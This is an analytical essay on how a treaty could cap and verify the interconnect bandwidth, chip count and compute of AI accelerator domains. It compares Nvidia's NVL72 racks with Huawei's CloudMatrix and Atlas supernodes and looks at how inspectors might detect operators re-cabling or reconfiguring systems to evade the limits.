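Bisection bandwidth is hard to determine for Huawei's systems. Epoch AI says the company publishes neither that figure nor the speed between any two chips, and that its figure for each Ascend 950 is only the rate at which a chip can feed data into the network. In the sample, the 100-terabyte cap clearly catches the CloudMatrix 384 but may miss the newer and larger Atlas 950. Missing the larger system would be odd for a treaty about scale, but it wouldn't necessarily be wrong.

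An operator could pass a bisection test by leaving out some links between racks and adding them afterwards. Inspectors could counter this by rating the machine as if every port were in use, which gives an upper limit that the operator can't lower by unplugging cables. But a machine with low bisection bandwidth can still contain fast groups of hundreds of chips, and the bisection of the whole machine doesn't matter for a model that fits in one of those groups.

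### Computing power per domain

A limit on computing power per domain is the most direct of these caps, and setting it at 250 petaflops in BF16 would put the closest pair on the same side of the limit. The problem of number format can be solved, because TPP already covers all formats.

As with aggregate bandwidth, the operator can split one big domain into several small ones, possibly with little loss in speed. In a benchmark without a response-time limit, four GB300 racks with no shared scale-up network gave nearly the same throughput per chip as one rack. To prevent this, the treaty could count all the domains that work together as one. The cap would then apply to a cluster, and the treaty would no longer need a limit on links, only a way to tell which chips are connected.

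### Switches, optical modules and copper

Inspectors could count switch chips and optical modules in a rack, and customs officers could count them at a border. But such counts would go out of date as parts get faster. The Atlas 960E has 5,500 optical engines, about as many as the CloudMatrix's 5,376 scale-up modules. Each engine carries 7.2 terabits a second instead of 0.4, so the new machine has 18 times the optical capacity. Adding up the capacity of the parts would fix this, but that is another way of counting bandwidth.

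Switch counts are no better, because a mesh with direct links between chips needs few switches, and optical circuit switches have no switch chips in the data path. Huawei launched all-optical switching equipment for UnifiedBus in September 2026, according to *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场* (李, 2026).

A treaty could instead allow copper scale-up links and ban optical ones. In 2025 that rule would have separated Nvidia's rack from Huawei's supernode, but both companies are now moving to copper for short links and optics for long ones, Huawei with the Atlas 950 and Nvidia with its planned eight-rack NVL576. Even the CloudMatrix 384 almost certainly has copper on its circuit boards.

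The UB-Mesh paper estimates that only 6 percent of the cables in its 8,192-chip design would need to be optical, so a ban on optics might not prevent a domain of many hundreds of chips. The ban could also cover racks that nobody meant to restrict. 林 expects optical links to replace copper inside racks because copper's reach shrinks as link speeds rise.

### Limits based on published figures

In October 2026, Nvidia lowered the Rubin rack's published link bandwidth to 216 terabytes a second, from the 260 in Wccftech's earlier specification table. Under the sample cap of 250, that revision would have brought the rack within the legal limit. If Nvidia is right that the benchmarks already used the production specifications, the hardware itself had not changed.

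Other published figures for the same rack also differ. Tom's Hardware reported at the launch that it had nine switches with 28 terabytes a second each, which adds up to 252, but the same sentence gave the total as 260, probably because someone had rounded 28.8 down to 28. Lockwood lists 250 for one rack and 260 for a group of eight, though eight racks added together would have about 2,080. Whether one rack exceeded a cap of 250 would therefore depend on which published figure the inspector used.

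Huawei's figures have changed by about as much. Xu announced 2 terabytes a second for the Ascend 950, but the product page lists 1.68, 16 percent less. 董 and 白 reported that the machine's maximum size fell from the 8,192 chips announced to 1,024. Together, the two reductions cut its aggregate bandwidth by nearly 90 percent.

Such errors are easy to make when figures follow different conventions. In *Huawei's Interconnect Bet*, Liao lists the CloudMatrix at 1,075,200 gigabits a second, which counts one direction, and the Atlas 950 at 16 petabytes a second, which counts both. Dividing one by the other makes the planned Atlas look 119 times as fast, about twice the true ratio.

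Physical capacity is a better ceiling for a treaty than the highest speed a maker has ever claimed, which the 2022 American rule used. A limit based on claims would give makers a reason to claim less than their chips can do, then raise the speed later with new firmware. If Nvidia cut Rubin's interconnect speed by using only 30 of its 36 links, the other six would still be in the rack, and an inspector should count them. If it slowed the lanes instead, the inspector would have to know whether they could run faster again. Nvidia hasn't said which it did.

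Whatever method it uses, the treaty should specify whether bandwidth is counted in one direction or both, and whether coding overhead is included. The limit should also be well above the figure for any machine the treaty is meant to allow. Both makers' figures per chip changed by about a sixth between announcement and sale, so a margin of at least 20 percent seems prudent.

### What an inspector could see

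Huawei's network is easier to see, but Nvidia's is harder to change.

In a CloudMatrix 384, the second switch tier fills four racks of its own, and thousands of fibres connect them to the 12 compute racks. An inspector could recognise the supernode from the room's layout, count the switch racks, and check the modules at both ends of a sample of fibres.

The operator can also re-plug those fibres. Each node has one link to each of the 16 second-tier switch chips in a sub-plane. To split the machine into two separate halves without losing bandwidth, workers would give each half eight of those 16 chips and move half of the links, about 1,344 of the 2,688 optical connections. At a minute each, that is 22 hours of work, so ten people could do it in an afternoon before an inspection and undo it the next day. Seals on the cables or unannounced visits would make this much harder.

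Optical circuit switches remove the manual work of reconnecting cabinets. 陶 reported that the Atlas 950 shown in July uses them between cabinets, so an operator could change the connections by sending a command, with no visible change in the room. An inspector would need the switch's settings and a trustworthy record of past settings, and the treaty would have to rate the machine by the largest domain the switches could form.

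Nvidia's 72 chips and their switches sit in one rack, where the trays plug into a fixed spine of copper cartridges. Lockwood counts about 5,000 cables in the spine, two miles in total. Inspectors couldn't check every cable, but they would have little need to. The chips use every port on the switches, so an operator can't add a 73rd chip or connect a second rack over NVLink without replacing switch trays. Inspectors could determine the size of each domain by counting the racks and looking for NVLink cables that leave them.

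Inspectors could not tell the link speed by looking at Nvidia's rack, because the same spine could carry 3.0 or 3.6 terabytes a second per chip. The rack is not sealed, since technicians swap trays while it runs, but inspectors could put tamper-evident seals on the cartridges. This advantage would shrink with the NVL576, whose second layer of switches would connect to the racks by fibre, much as Huawei's does.

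Inspectors could verify a cap on chips per domain fairly well on both machines, as long as nobody moves Huawei's fibres. To verify a bandwidth cap, they would need a test or a specification they trust.

### Drawing the boundary with a speed test

Most ways around these caps depend on where a domain ends, so the treaty needs a definition of "domain" that an operator can't change by renaming a network.

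In July 2026, Peng Cheng Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and an industry association published a white paper with 38 organisations taking part, which 陈 (2026) describes in *一文看懂昇腾超节点*. The white paper defines a supernode much as Huawei does, as several physical nodes that share memory addresses and behave as one computer.

The definition covers Nvidia's rack as well as Huawei's machines, and China might accept it more readily than an American one. But memory addressing depends partly on settings. Hu and colleagues had to change firmware and switch settings before one CPU in a CloudMatrix could read another's memory across nodes, so an operator could presumably disable such access too. The definition also sets no minimum speed.

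A speed test would be harder to evade. Inspectors would find the largest group in which every chip can simultaneously send data evenly to all the others at a set rate. The table gives the size of this group, calculated from published link speeds using the UB-Mesh layout for the Atlas 950 and assuming that Nvidia's scale-out network is non-blocking.

| Rate per chip, one way | GB200 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Atlas 950 |
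|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GB/s | 72 chips | the whole cluster | 384 chips | 1,024 chips |
| 300 GB/s | 72 chips | 72 chips | 384 chips | 64 chips |
| 500 GB/s | 72 chips | 72 chips | 1 chip | fewer than 64 chips |

With a threshold of 300 gigabytes a second, the groups match the domains that Nvidia and Huawei describe, except that the Atlas 950 splits into its 16 cabinets. With a threshold of 100, a group extends beyond a single Vera Rubin rack, because each Rubin chip can send 225 gigabytes a second over its scale-out network, almost two-thirds of an Ascend 910C's scale-up speed.

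The useful range for the threshold is therefore narrow, between 225 and 350 gigabytes a second. A lower threshold would count a whole Rubin cluster as one machine, and a higher one would exclude the CloudMatrix 384. The next generation of scale-out networks could eliminate this range, so the treaty would need a technical body that can raise the threshold, or it would have to accept that whole clusters count as single machines.

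The test has weaknesses. Software reaches only part of a network's rated speed, and neither team that measured the CloudMatrix published a test with all 768 dies sending at once. An operator could also slow the links during a visit. Inspectors would need to bring their own test program, run it without warning and compare the result with the physical capacity implied by the number of ports. A result far below that capacity would be a reason to look further.

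### What depends on the treaty's purpose

The numbers alone are enough to reject the link medium (copper or optical), the parts counts and bandwidth per unit of compute. A maker could get past a limit on any of these with a change it already plans to make for other reasons. Limits on chips per domain or bandwidth per chip would restrict the two countries unevenly. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the governments want.

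If a treaty aims to limit the total computing power available for training, a cap on each domain would do little. Nvidia describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips and 160 exaflops in BF16, more than 500 times the speed of a CloudMatrix 384. The site would have about 555 domains, each within the sample caps on chips and aggregate bandwidth. Those two caps would restrict Huawei most, although Epoch AI estimates that its 2026 chips will have less than 4 percent of the combined computing power of Nvidia's. To limit the total, the treaty should count computing power per site or per group of linked sites.

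If the aim is to stop anyone from serving very large models quickly, link speed matters more, but the caps would have to be much lower. A model with 10 trillion parameters, the size Huawei advertises the Atlas 960E for, takes up about 10 terabytes at one byte per parameter. One Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes of memory. A cap of 100 chips would therefore still allow the fastest rack on the market to run such a model, while a cap of eight chips with slow links between groups would not.

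A third aim might be a rule that inspectors can check easily, even if it measures capability badly. Chips per domain is then the best interconnect quantity to count, since it needs no performance test. The governments would have to accept that a permitted Nvidia domain may be faster than a forbidden Huawei one.

Choosing a quantity is hardest when the treaty must look fair to both countries. A cap on BF16 speed would treat the closest pair of machines almost equally, but this is a coincidence between two machines released a year apart. The Atlas 950 needs 1,024 chips to reach 1.7 times the Vera Rubin rack's BF16 speed, and it is slower than the rack in eight-bit formats. Any cap that looks fair today would probably favour one side within a generation or two, so a schedule for revising it would matter as much as the choice of quantity.
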